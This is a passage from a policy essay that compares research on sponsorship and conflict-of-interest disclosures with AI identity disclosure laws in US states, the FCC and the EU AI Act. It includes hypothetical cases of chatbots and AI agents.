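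In *Sponsorship disclosure* (Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, 2012), 116 people watched a television program with no disclosure, a three-second disclosure or a six-second one. Viewers recognised the sponsored item as advertising mainly when the disclosure lasted six seconds. They then trusted the item less, and liked the brand less as a result. Both disclosures also made viewers remember the brand better, so a disclosure can give the sponsor some extra publicity. The FCC's four-second minimum for candidates' television advertisements falls between the two durations.

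A replication with 221 teenagers, using an episode about a new brand of shoes, did not find the same result. Sixty percent of those shown the disclosure said they had not seen one. Neither disclosure duration made them more likely to recognise the item as advertising, though they remembered the brand more often.

The form of the label also affects whether viewers recognise advertising. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, in *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types*, recorded where 149 viewers looked. A "PP" logo, for "product placement", was the least effective label, and the logo together with the sentence "This program contains product placement" was the most effective, partly because it drew more of their attention.

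Some of the lowest recognition rates come from *native advertising*, paid articles that look like a publication's own. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Wojdynski and Evans. In the first, 242 people read a news page containing a paid article, whose label had one of four wordings and one of three positions. Only 17 people (7 percent) identified the article as advertising. Readers were about seven times as likely to recognize it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used vaguer phrases such as "brand voice" or "presented by". Assuming roughly equal groups, only about 12 percent of readers who saw the clearer wordings recognized the advertising.

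The second experiment tracked readers' eyes. Ninety percent looked at a label in the middle of the article, 60 percent at one below it, and 40 percent at one above it. The FTC had recommended putting the label at the top, but people quickly skip past the top of a web page to reach the story. Although at least 40 percent of readers looked at the label wherever it appeared, only 17 percent overall recognised the article as an advertisement. Many who looked at the label must therefore have failed at the second or third step.

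Later work suggests that these low figures hold beyond one sample. Amazeen reports in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* that fewer than 10 percent of a representative sample of 800 Americans recognised a labelled native advertisement as commercial. Preparing readers seems to help. Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, found that an "inoculation" method made recognition more likely. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) found that showing a separate warning first made a sponsorship label more likely to arouse distrust. A law that requires only the label would leave out this preparation.

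### Recognising an advertisement and understanding its purpose

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), which combines 473 estimates from 61 papers on labels in films, television, blogs, games and other media. It expresses each effect as a correlation, which would be zero if a label made no difference. The table shows the averages for the main outcomes.

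| Outcome | Average effect of a label | Data sets | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | +0.26 | 19 | Moderate, but very uneven |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | +0.26 | 17 | Moderate, but uneven |
| Finding the message or source credible | −0.13 | 26 | Small |
| Liking the brand | −0.11 | 33 | Small |
| Recalling the brand | +0.10 | 12 | Unsettled |
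| Intending to buy or take similar action | −0.02 | 19 | Close to zero |

In groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.26 means that the average person who gets the label scores about half a standard deviation higher than the average person who doesn't. The effect on liking the brand is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the effect on intentions is about a twentieth, which could easily be chance. Labels therefore do much more to help people recognise what they are looking at than to change what they plan to do. The last row covers stated intentions, which predict purchases imperfectly, so the effect on behaviour is less certain than the sample of more than 137,000 people might suggest.

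The effect on recognition varies with the label and the audience. Labels containing the word "advertising" had an average effect of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for other labels. The average was 0.30 among adults but only 0.02 among children and adolescents, who arguably need the most help. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the averages themselves because they are mostly between different experiments, and the experiments with blunter labels may have differed in other ways.

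Stating the purpose also seems to help. Labels that mentioned the intent to persuade raised understanding of that intent by 0.45, compared with 0.20 for other labels. The higher figure is based on only six estimates, but it is consistent with the chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. In that experiment, disclosing the bot's aim and instructions reduced persuasion, but disclosing only that it was an AI did not.

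Recognising an advertisement and understanding its purpose sound like the same thing, but Eisend and colleagues found that they had different consequences. They estimated how each was related to memory and to opinion of the brand. People who recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better but liked it about as much as anyone else. People who understood that it was trying to persuade them liked the brand less. Multiplying the label's effect on understanding by the relationship between understanding and liking gives roughly the label's whole effect on liking:

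0.257 × (−0.326) ≈ −0.08

This shows how a chain of moderate effects can end in a small one, since each step passes on only part of the change from the step before. The second number is less certain than the first because the experimenters assigned the labels at random but could not control who understood them. People who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to suspect its motives.

The effect of a label depends on when it appears. Labels shown after the content reduced credibility by 0.42 on average, while the average for all other labels was close to zero. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens found that a label shown before or during a program gave viewers time to recognise the sponsored part and think about it critically. Both results would make sense if an early label helps people judge what they are watching and a late one makes them feel tricked. In that case, a rule meant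 to inform audiences should require an early label, even if a late one would damage the sponsor more.

That damage also extends to the publisher. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers who recognised a paid article as advertising generally thought less of both the brand and the publisher. In Amazeen and Muddiman's experiment, attitudes toward the publisher and its perceived credibility both fell, and attitudes fell further for online outlets than for long-established ones. A publisher that chooses a vague label therefore avoids damage to its reputation, which supports the premise that speakers gain by hiding the source. The damage may be shrinking, though. The meta-analysis found that labels hurt opinions of the brand less in more recent experiments, while their effect on recognition held steady.

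### Naming the sponsor

The Facebook experiment with David Beckham also tested when people need a label. When Illy posted the picture under its own name, participants rated it 6.07 out of 7 as advertising without a label and 6.13 with one they noticed. When Beckham posted it, the label raised the rating from 4.98 to 6.07, the same as for Illy's unlabelled post. The label made little difference when the source was already obvious, which is good support for the obviousness exception in broadcast law, at least for a familiar kind of advertisement. The main weakness of this evidence is that the labelled groups again include only people who noticed the label.

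American broadcasters must name the sponsor, rather than use the word "advertising" as Representative Celler wanted in 1927. The meta-analysis gives some reason to think that Celler's wording would have worked better. Labels that named the brand had an effect of 0.32 on brand recall, whereas labels that didn't name it had roughly none. But labels that named the brand were no better at making people recognise the content as advertising or understand its purpose. If anything they were slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. A viewer who sees a presenter admire the shoes in a shoe shop already knows which brand is involved, but may not know that the brand paid.

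Voters usually know that a campaign advertisement is trying to persuade them but may not know who is behind it. Naming the sponsor could therefore add much more than it does for shoes, depending on which name appears. An experiment that tested only a name like "Californians Against Regulatory Excess" could find no effect even if naming the tobacco companies behind it would have changed votes. A state-funded broadcaster's name also need not reveal which government pays for it. Experiments with coffee and shoes cannot show how audiences would respond to learning that a tobacco company or a foreign ministry is the sponsor, so the small average effects in the table should not be read as evidence that they wouldn't care.

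### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

The experiments so far varied only the label and kept the speaker the same. In practice, the speaker also knows about the disclosure and may behave differently because of it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with people who had a *conflict of interest*, meaning they stood to gain from giving bad advice.

The details appear in Cain's dissertation, which has the same title. The experimenters asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University either to guess the value of six jars of coins or to advise someone who was guessing. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. For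 half of the advisers who gained from high guesses, the experimenters disclosed this incentive to the guesser in a note in large bold type under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
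| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, raising it by another $4. Guessers who were warned moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than guessers who were not. They made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may strategically inflate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty once the client "has been warned", which the researchers call *moral licensing*. They tested both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

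In the coin experiment, the average guess after disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly right, which makes the result less damning than it first looks. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice happened to push their guesses toward the true value. Students given the disclosure did worse because their guesses were more scattered, as some ignored the advice and others still trusted it.

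A second experiment avoided this problem by using local house prices, which participants could judge better. It had 261 participants, kept each adviser with the same client for four rounds, and had advisers write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Clients who received the warning discounted the advice significantly this time, which tended to make them more accurate. But the discounting did not make up for the extra exaggeration, and Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as before.

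One reason clients discount too little is that a number is hard to ignore once it is in mind. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. They told some students outright that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high or artificially low. The students' answers followed the suggestion anyway, and the warnings made no significant difference. The warned students had been told of the person's intent and could win money for accuracy, so they seem to have failed at the last step, revising an opinion.

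### Replies and later tests

Other researchers have found that disclosure can improve advice. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same effect when clients could punish bad advice, and Sunita Sah found it when disclosure reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was plainly a lie, and feedback soon exposed it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the client asked for one. By contrast, a doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the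 drug, and a patient who gets worse cannot tell whether the advice was biased or the illness was severe.

Cain is defending his own results, but the objection is fair, and Church and Kuang concede much of it in their paper. It narrows the disagreement without fully settling it. Both sides' results fit the view that disclosure improves advice when bad advice is discovered and has bad consequences for the adviser. Where clients can't tell good advice from bad, disclosure may make advisers worse. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They still conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

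Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes an experiment on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man asked more than 250 passengers to complete a short survey in exchange for their choice of $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Eight percent chose the lottery when he gave no advice, and 20 percent did when he recommended it. When he also said that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42 percent did, even though they trusted him less. Rejecting his advice would have meant hinting that he was biased and depriving him of the bonus.

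This effect seems to depend on personal contact. In a related experiment by the same three researchers, 84 percent of people followed plainly bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 52 percent when they learned of it from someone else. Compliance also fell from 88 to 50 percent when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. Someone reading a label on a news article has no adviser to be polite to, so the ferry result is better evidence about salespeople and doctors than about printed notices.

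### When disclosure raises trust

In some experiments, people trusted the speaker more after a disclosure. Sah and two other researchers showed people aged 18 to 24 a recent graduate's real blog post about making a small apartment seem bigger, which praised a website for finding apartments. When the post included a statement in bold that the website had paid for it, readers rated the blogger as more of an expert and were more inclined to follow the advice. Fewer than half could recall the statement afterwards. Readers seem to have taken it as a vague sign of professional standing, since the effect shrank when the researchers asked them to write down their thoughts about the statement.

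Doctors' disclosures can have a similar effect. Sah and other colleagues studied recordings of more than 250 consultations with men who had prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation were both reasonable treatments. Of the patients whose surgeon admitted a bias toward surgery, 71 percent had the operation, compared with 26 percent of the others. Surgeons who admitted a bias may also have pushed surgery harder, so the researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. The gap was smaller, with 74 percent of the men who heard the admission choosing surgery, compared with 65 percent of those who did not. The men who heard it also had more confidence in the surgeon's expertise.

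These findings suggest that disclosure does not always lower trust. The averages in the meta-analysis suggest that raising trust is the less common result for sponsored content, but results vary widely around those averages. A disclosure such as "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased toward surgery" gives a credential along with the warning. Disclosing that a blogger was paid may also serve as a credential if readers assume that companies pay only people worth listening to.

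An experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, tested disclosure outside the laboratory. Before their appointments, some of about 1,900 patients received a letter from the hospital disclosing that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. Sending the letter in advance avoided the pressure of a face-to-face disclosure and gave patients time to think. Afterwards, 57 percent of these patients knew about the payments. Yet the group trusted their doctors about as much as patients who had received an ordinary appointment letter, and missed or cancelled about as many appointments. Of those who remembered the disclosure, only 6 percent said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. Some may have judged the payments harmless, while others may have preferred not to dwell on them because finding another doctor takes time and effort that a sick person may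 not have.

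## What AI identity laws require, compared with sponsorship rules

Most AI identity laws require a notice only when people might otherwise think they were dealing with a human. Broadcast law requires a station to announce that someone has paid for a program unless the audience can already tell who paid. A regulator applying the broadcast rule therefore starts by checking whether anyone paid, while one applying a typical chatbot law has to judge what a customer would have believed.

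The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026 alone. The table compares the main laws with the two sponsorship duties.

| Law | Trigger | Who must give notice | What it must convey | When | Main exceptions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcast rule | Payment or anything else of value | The station | That someone paid, and who | During the broadcast | Obvious sponsors; routine free records and props | FCC fines; prosecution for hiding payments |
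| FTC influencer rule | A material connection | Endorser, brand and agencies | The connection | With the endorsement | Connections the audience expects | Usually an order; rarely a fine for a first offence |
| California SB 1001 (2018) | Intent to deceive, in order to sell or win votes | Whoever uses the bot | That it is a bot | Not fixed | All other purposes | None of its own |
| California SB 243 (2025) | A reasonable person would be misled, or the user is a known minor | Operator of a companion chatbot | That it is AI | Not fixed; reminders every three hours for known minors | Customer service bots, some game characters, voice assistants | Lawsuits for $1,000 or more |
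| California AB 1609 (2026) | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | That it is artificial and not human | Not fixed | Business lines, most hospital communications, credit bureaus | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Utah (2025) | A clear question, or a high-risk professional service | Seller or licensed professional | That it is AI | When asked; at the start if high-risk | Safe harbour for bots that disclose throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation |
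| Maine (2025) | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Anyone using a chatbot in trade | That it is not human | Not fixed | None listed | Up to $1,000 |
| New York, advertisements (2025) | A computer-made performer, if the producer knows | Producer of the advertisement | That the performer is synthetic | In the advertisement | Audio, translation, many advertisements for films and games | $1,000, then $5,000 |
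| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with people | Provider | That it is AI; for agents, also whom they act for | By the first interaction | Obvious cases; authorised crime-fighting | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### California moves away from intent

California's SB 1001 is the oldest AI identity law in the table and the hardest to violate. According to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person violates it only if they use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity. Their purpose must also be to knowingly deceive that person "about the content of the communication" in order to make a sale or influence a vote.

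A California landlord might use an assistant like Elise, whose maker boasted that visitors mistook it for a real person, and might want renters to make the same mistake. If everything the assistant tells renters about the rent and floor plans is true, the landlord can still argue that nobody was deceived about the content. A court might reply that the speaker's identity is part of the content, though the statute lists the two separately.

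Broadcast law does not require intent to mislead. Sinclair blamed human error for its unlabelled cancer stories, but this did not excuse it, because the offence was the missing announcement. Under a rule like SB 1001, which does require intent, the same explanation, if true, would have been a complete defence.

A later bill, AB 410, would have removed the intent test. As amended, it covered any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could take for a human, whatever its purpose. The bot would have had to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully if asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that in 2018, before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation on any subject, legislators worried mainly about commerce and elections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that such a broad duty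 would violate the First Amendment. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025).

California has instead passed narrower laws that do not require intent. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, which are AI systems built to maintain a human-like social relationship with the user over time. AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

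Under the final wording, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a business may never represent its chatbot as a human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". The June version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), required a notice only if that person "would be misled". The change should make cases a little easier to prove. The business must also give the notice in the same medium as the conversation, so a line on its website would not be enough when a chatbot answers the telephone.

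AB 1609 also lets customers act on the disclosure by asking for a human agent. During business hours, the company must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. A customer with a wrong bill can't take the problem to another company, whereas a radio listener who dislikes paid records can change the station.

A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill, and labour groups complained that companies were using chatbots to replace human agents. Coase similarly observed that established music publishers stood to gain from ending payola. The union's interest in protecting jobs helps explain why the law also guarantees access to human staff, but it is not a reason to reject the notice.

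### What a reasonable person would think

Maine has the plainest version of the test. Under the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025), nobody may use a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer is clearly notified that they are not. In its guide *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, the vendor CompliancePoint puts the penalty at up to $1,000 and interprets the law as covering even pre-recorded messages.

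This resembles the FTC's rule for influencers more than the broadcast rule, since both depend on what the audience expects. But the FTC requires disclosure even if only a significant minority would be surprised by the influencer's connection to the advertiser. The state laws refer to a reasonable person and do not address cases where only a minority would be misled. As chatbots become routine, a company could argue that no reasonable customer now expects a human in a chat window. If courts accepted that argument, the company would no longer have to disclose the chatbot, even to customers who still mistook it for a person and therefore needed the notice.

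The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a seller to disclose its use of AI only when a customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request". EliseAI's rent-collection bot followed much the same policy. The weakness of this approach is that a customer who is convinced they are talking to a person has no reason to ask.

Utah makes an exception for licensed professionals, who must disclose the AI at the start if it collects sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or gives advice that people could reasonably rely on for significant decisions. Under a safe harbour, the state will not take enforcement action over these disclosures against sellers or professionals whose AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout. A cautious seller may therefore disclose more than the law requires, since a permanent label is simpler than training a bot to recognise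 every clear question about whether it is an AI.

Utah's AI law also includes a small sponsorship rule. A mental health chatbot may not advertise a specific product during a conversation unless it clearly identifies the advertisement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). A user who knows the counsellor is a machine may still not realise that its suggestion of a sleep aid is an advertisement.

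### Companion chatbots and repeated notices

Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. The laws differ in which products they cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, except business tools and other narrow uses, while most of the others cover only bots that have human-like traits and keep up a relationship with the user.

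They also differ on timing. New York requires a notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. California requires reminders every three hours only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Draft rules proposed by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would require providers of AI services that imitate human personalities to tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them when they log back in or seem to be growing dependent, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

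American broadcasters have a limited duty to repeat disclosures. They must announce the sponsor of a longer political program twice, which helps people who tuned in late. A companion chatbot's user has been there from the start, but may have read the notice and gradually stopped thinking about it, so repeating it serves as a reminder.

Several companion chatbot laws let users sue. California allows claims of at least $1,000, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that Oregon allows $1,000 per violation. Private lawsuits are better suited to missing AI notices than to payola, because a chatbot user can save the conversation and show that it contained no notice, while a radio listener can't prove from hearing a song that the station was paid to play it.

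All the companion laws except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content. California has since gone beyond SB 243 by requiring risk assessments, age checks and limits on advertising for companion chatbots that children can use, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. In these laws the identity notice is a small part of a child safety regime, whereas sponsorship law requires little beyond the announcement.

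### Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act

The EU requires a notice by default and makes the company justify leaving it out. Article 50(1) places this duty on the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is AI. The rule has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026.

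The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines are far more specific than any of the state laws. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

#### When the AI is obvious

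A provider may omit the notice if the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The provider must identify the system's likely users, including people outside its target market, and consider an average member of that group. The Commission wants the exception limited to cases where that person would have "almost no doubt". If the likely users include children, elderly people or others who find AI harder to recognise, the provider cannot rely on what is obvious to everyone else.

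The Commission reasons that people may know chatbots exist and still not recognise one when it answers them. Its guidelines therefore also reject the argument that public awareness of chatbots makes disclosure unnecessary, an argument that could weaken the American laws.

A coding assistant sold only to professional developers passes the test, and so does a character in a single-player game if all its players can tell that no other human is involved. An ordinary help-desk chatbot fails if its users may think a person is replying. A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal also fails.

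The broadcast exception is easier to apply because when a soap advertisement names the soap, the audience already has the information a disclosure would add. A fluent reply about a late parcel doesn't show whether a person wrote it. The experiment with David Beckham's coffee picture supported the broadcast exception, but it gives little reason to extend that exception to chatbots, which are getting harder to tell from people.

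#### Notices that are not enough

The law leaves the form of the notice to the provider, but the Commission lists several that fail on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, a web address or the product's documentation
- a watermark or other marking that only software can read
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like image that may mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
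- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs", meaning large language models

The last two have the same defect as "This program is sponsored by the Sink Man". Each is true but omits the fact the law was meant to give the audience. A customer who reads that a website uses AI does not learn whether AI is writing the replies she is reading.

One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission worries that people stop noticing banners that appear everywhere, so it reserves periodic reminders for riskier situations. These include conversations with children or people in distress, financial and health advice, complaints handling, and AI companions that users may become attached to. The Commission sets no interval for the reminders, so a European operator has to judge when a user might have forgotten that they are talking to an AI, whereas a New York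 operator can set a three-hour timer.

The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. The duty to correct confusion goes well beyond Utah's because it protects people who have not thought to ask.

#### Agents must name whom they act for

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines comes closest to sponsorship law. It requires AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking, buying and negotiating, to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated the authority and who will answer for the result.

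The FCC's 1944 rule on agents who buy airtime follows a similar principle. Paragraph 31 also partly addresses Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's complaint that the EU rule leaves out a chatbot's purpose, because the recipient of an agent's message should at least learn whose interests the agent serves, though not what it has been told to achieve. For an ordinary chatbot, the guidelines still require only the identity notice.

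The legal basis for this second disclosure, of the principal, is thin. Article 50(1) requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not mention a principal. The FCC lost in 2022 because it had added sources to Congress's list, and a provider could similarly object that the European Commission has added a disclosure the law does not contain. A European court might be more willing than the American court was to read the article in light of its purpose, which includes reducing impersonation and fraud, and that reading could support disclosing the principal.

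#### Who carries the duty

Placing the duty on the provider helps where section 317(c) fails, such as when a landlord believes a leasing service's false assurance that people write its replies. Under Article 50(1), whoever put the software into service under its own name must build in the notice, whatever the landlord knows, so the duty falls on the party that knows the replies are automated. American state laws mostly place the duty on the business that runs the chatbot, and Orrick warns that companies that license a chatbot from someone else may have little control over its design.

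Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places no duty on social networks and broadcasters that only carry other people's AI content, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. An American station, by contrast, must make the sponsorship announcement itself even when somebody else produced the program. The Act's separate labelling rule for deepfakes also doesn't cover a company that commissions an advertisement but leaves decisions about AI to its agency. But under the FTC's rule, a brand is responsible for what its endorsers fail to disclose.

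The possible fines are much larger than in America. Authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. Small companies have a lower cap. Anyone affected may complain to the authorities, which can also investigate on their own initiative.

The maximum penalty for a first violation of AB 1609 is $5,000, which is 0.001 percent of the revenue of the smallest company it covers. The total penalty depends largely on whether prosecutors count each conversation or each badly designed chatbot as a violation, which the text does not specify. In the Sinclair case, the FCC multiplied its standard fine by 1,723 broadcasts. If each of 1,723 unlabelled conversations were a separate violation of AB 1609, the maximum would be $17,225,000.

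### Advertisements and telephone calls

New York's law on synthetic performers was signed in December 2025 and took effect in June 2026. Whoever produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any computer-made performer that is meant to look like a real person but is not recognisable as anyone in particular. The duty applies only if the producer actually knows about the performer, and the media that carry the advertisement are not liable.

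Viewers of an ordinary lipstick commercial already know who paid for it, but they may not know that the performer is synthetic, which is what the New York notice discloses. When a virtual influencer praises the lipstick on social media, viewers may be wrong about both whether the post is paid and whether the performer is real. The post may then need both the FTC's disclosure and New York's, because making one doesn't satisfy the requirement to make the other.

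In July 2024 the FCC tried to extend its sponsorship disclosure method to AI. It proposed, by three votes to two, that stations ask everyone who bought a political advertisement whether it contained AI-generated material. If the buyer said yes, the station would have to disclose this on the air and in its public files. The proposal followed section 317(c) in relying on the buyer's answer, so stations would not have to inspect the advertisement.

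That would have kept the older rule's weakness as well as its convenience, because a campaign that had faked a recording of its opponent could have answered no. An honest campaign that used AI to draw a harmless street scene would have had to carry the same label as an advertisement containing a fabricated speech. A sponsor's name helps viewers distinguish one advertisement from another, but "contains AI-generated content" does not tell them whether anything in the advertisement is false.

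The proposal also applied only to media under the FCC's authority. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, dissented partly because viewers would see a warning on a television advertisement but not on the same advertisement online. The commission did not adopt the rule before the November election, and Carr became chairman in January 2025.

The FCC had firmer legal authority over telephone calls. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal robocall law, so callers generally need consent to use them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the ruling helps state prosecutors pursue scammers but does not itself inform the people who answer. In August the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose the use of AI at the start of each call. This would have added to an existing federal requirement that artificial-voice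 messages identify the business responsible. The proposal had not become a rule either when control of the commission changed in January 2025.

An older California law on automatic dialling machines already requires both kinds of disclosure. Before the recording plays, a live person must state the nature of the call and the name of the business, ask whether the recipient consents to hear the message, and say if the message uses an artificial voice. Few of the newer chatbot laws require this much disclosure.

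### An AI agent emails a supplier

Suppose a bakery tells an AI agent to find cheaper flour. The agent writes to a mill as "Sam from purchasing", negotiates for a week and places an order.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the agent must say that it is an AI and that it acts for the bakery. A label at the top of the email would be enough. The duty applies even though the mill is a company, because a person there may read the message. If the mill's own AI handled the whole exchange and no person was meant to see it, the agent would not need to disclose anything. The agent's provider usually cannot predict whether a person will read a message, so it should design the agent to disclose whenever that is reasonably likely.

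None of the American laws in the table clearly covers Sam. SB 1001 mentions purchases, but an agent that means to buy the flour has not deceived the mill about the content of its messages. AB 1609 protects customers of very large businesses, but the mill is selling to a small one. The Utah and Maine laws protect consumers, which the mill is not.

The mill would probably care most about the bakery's name, since it needs to know who will pay. It also has some reason to care whether Sam is an AI, because if Sam agrees to a price that the bakery later disowns, the mill will want to know whether a person ever approved it. The Commission wants agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at steps such as authorisation, which should at least remind the bakery that it has delegated the decision.

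### A person sends replies that an AI drafted

Dana answers customer emails for a telephone company, and an AI drafts every reply. On Monday she reads each draft, checks it against the customer's account and corrects it. By Friday she is approving one every four seconds. The following week the company lets the system send replies automatically unless she stops them.

The guidelines treat Monday's emails as Dana's, because a person using AI as an aid is still the one interacting with the customer if she has "properly reviewed" what she sends. The automatic replies need a notice, and the possibility that a human might step in does not remove that duty. Friday's emails are harder to classify because the Commission does not say how careful a proper review must be in a conversation. For published articles, where human review can also remove the need for a label, it says that a superficial grammar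 check is not enough. Dana's four-second review would probably fail that standard.

American laws use different tests. Utah's definition of generative AI covers systems that work "with limited or no human oversight", which might describe the system on Friday but not on Monday. SB 1001 defines a bot as an account where substantially all the actions or posts are not the result of a person, and Dana could say that each click was her action. AB 1609 covers a chatbot that responds to the customer, so it may not cover a drafting tool that only Dana sees.

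The customer cannot tell these emails apart. A customer who wants a human to take responsibility for the answer has as much reason to want a notice on Friday as in the following week.

### A persona is asked whether it is human

A companion app offers a character called Mia, whose backstory includes a home town, a job and a difficult sister. The sign-up page states that Mia is an AI. Two months later, an adult user asks Mia whether she is a real person.

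The EU clearly requires Mia to say that she is an AI, whatever the sign-up page said. The system should also correct the user without being asked if he starts planning to meet her. From 2027, Washington will require operators to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. Tobey and colleagues found such a requirement in several other states, but only for chatbots talking to minors.

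California is less direct about adults. SB 243 requires a companion chatbot's operator to give notice if a reasonable person would be misled, without separately banning false answers. The operator could argue that the sign-up page gave that notice. But if Mia replied that she was a nurse from Fresno, that reply might itself mislead a reasonable person and require a new notice. AB 1609 protects adults more clearly when they deal with a large company's billing chatbot, because it forbids that answer outright.

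In Utah, a shopper's wording affects whether an AI must identify itself. "Am I talking to a human or an AI?" is a clear request, while "You must be tired after such a long shift" is not, even though it more strongly suggests that the shopper thinks the AI is human. The EU's duty to respond to apparent confusion would cover the second remark.

Some users know that Mia is an AI and want her to stay in character. The guidelines make no exception for a user who has asked the system to play a human and then asks, within the story, whether she is human. A provider could meet the rule by placing a small permanent label beside Mia's in-character reply, though the Commission's wording leaves some doubt about whether the label would count as an answer.

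Sponsorship law offers little guidance on a duty to answer truthfully when asked, because a radio audience cannot question the program. The station must make its announcement to everyone, including people who would never have wondered about sponsorship. A chatbot can answer a person's question and correct a mistake immediately. A duty to answer truthfully is therefore a useful addition to a general notice, but a poor replacement for it, because people who don't wonder whether they are talking to an AI won't ask.

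### Payments and degrees of AI involvement

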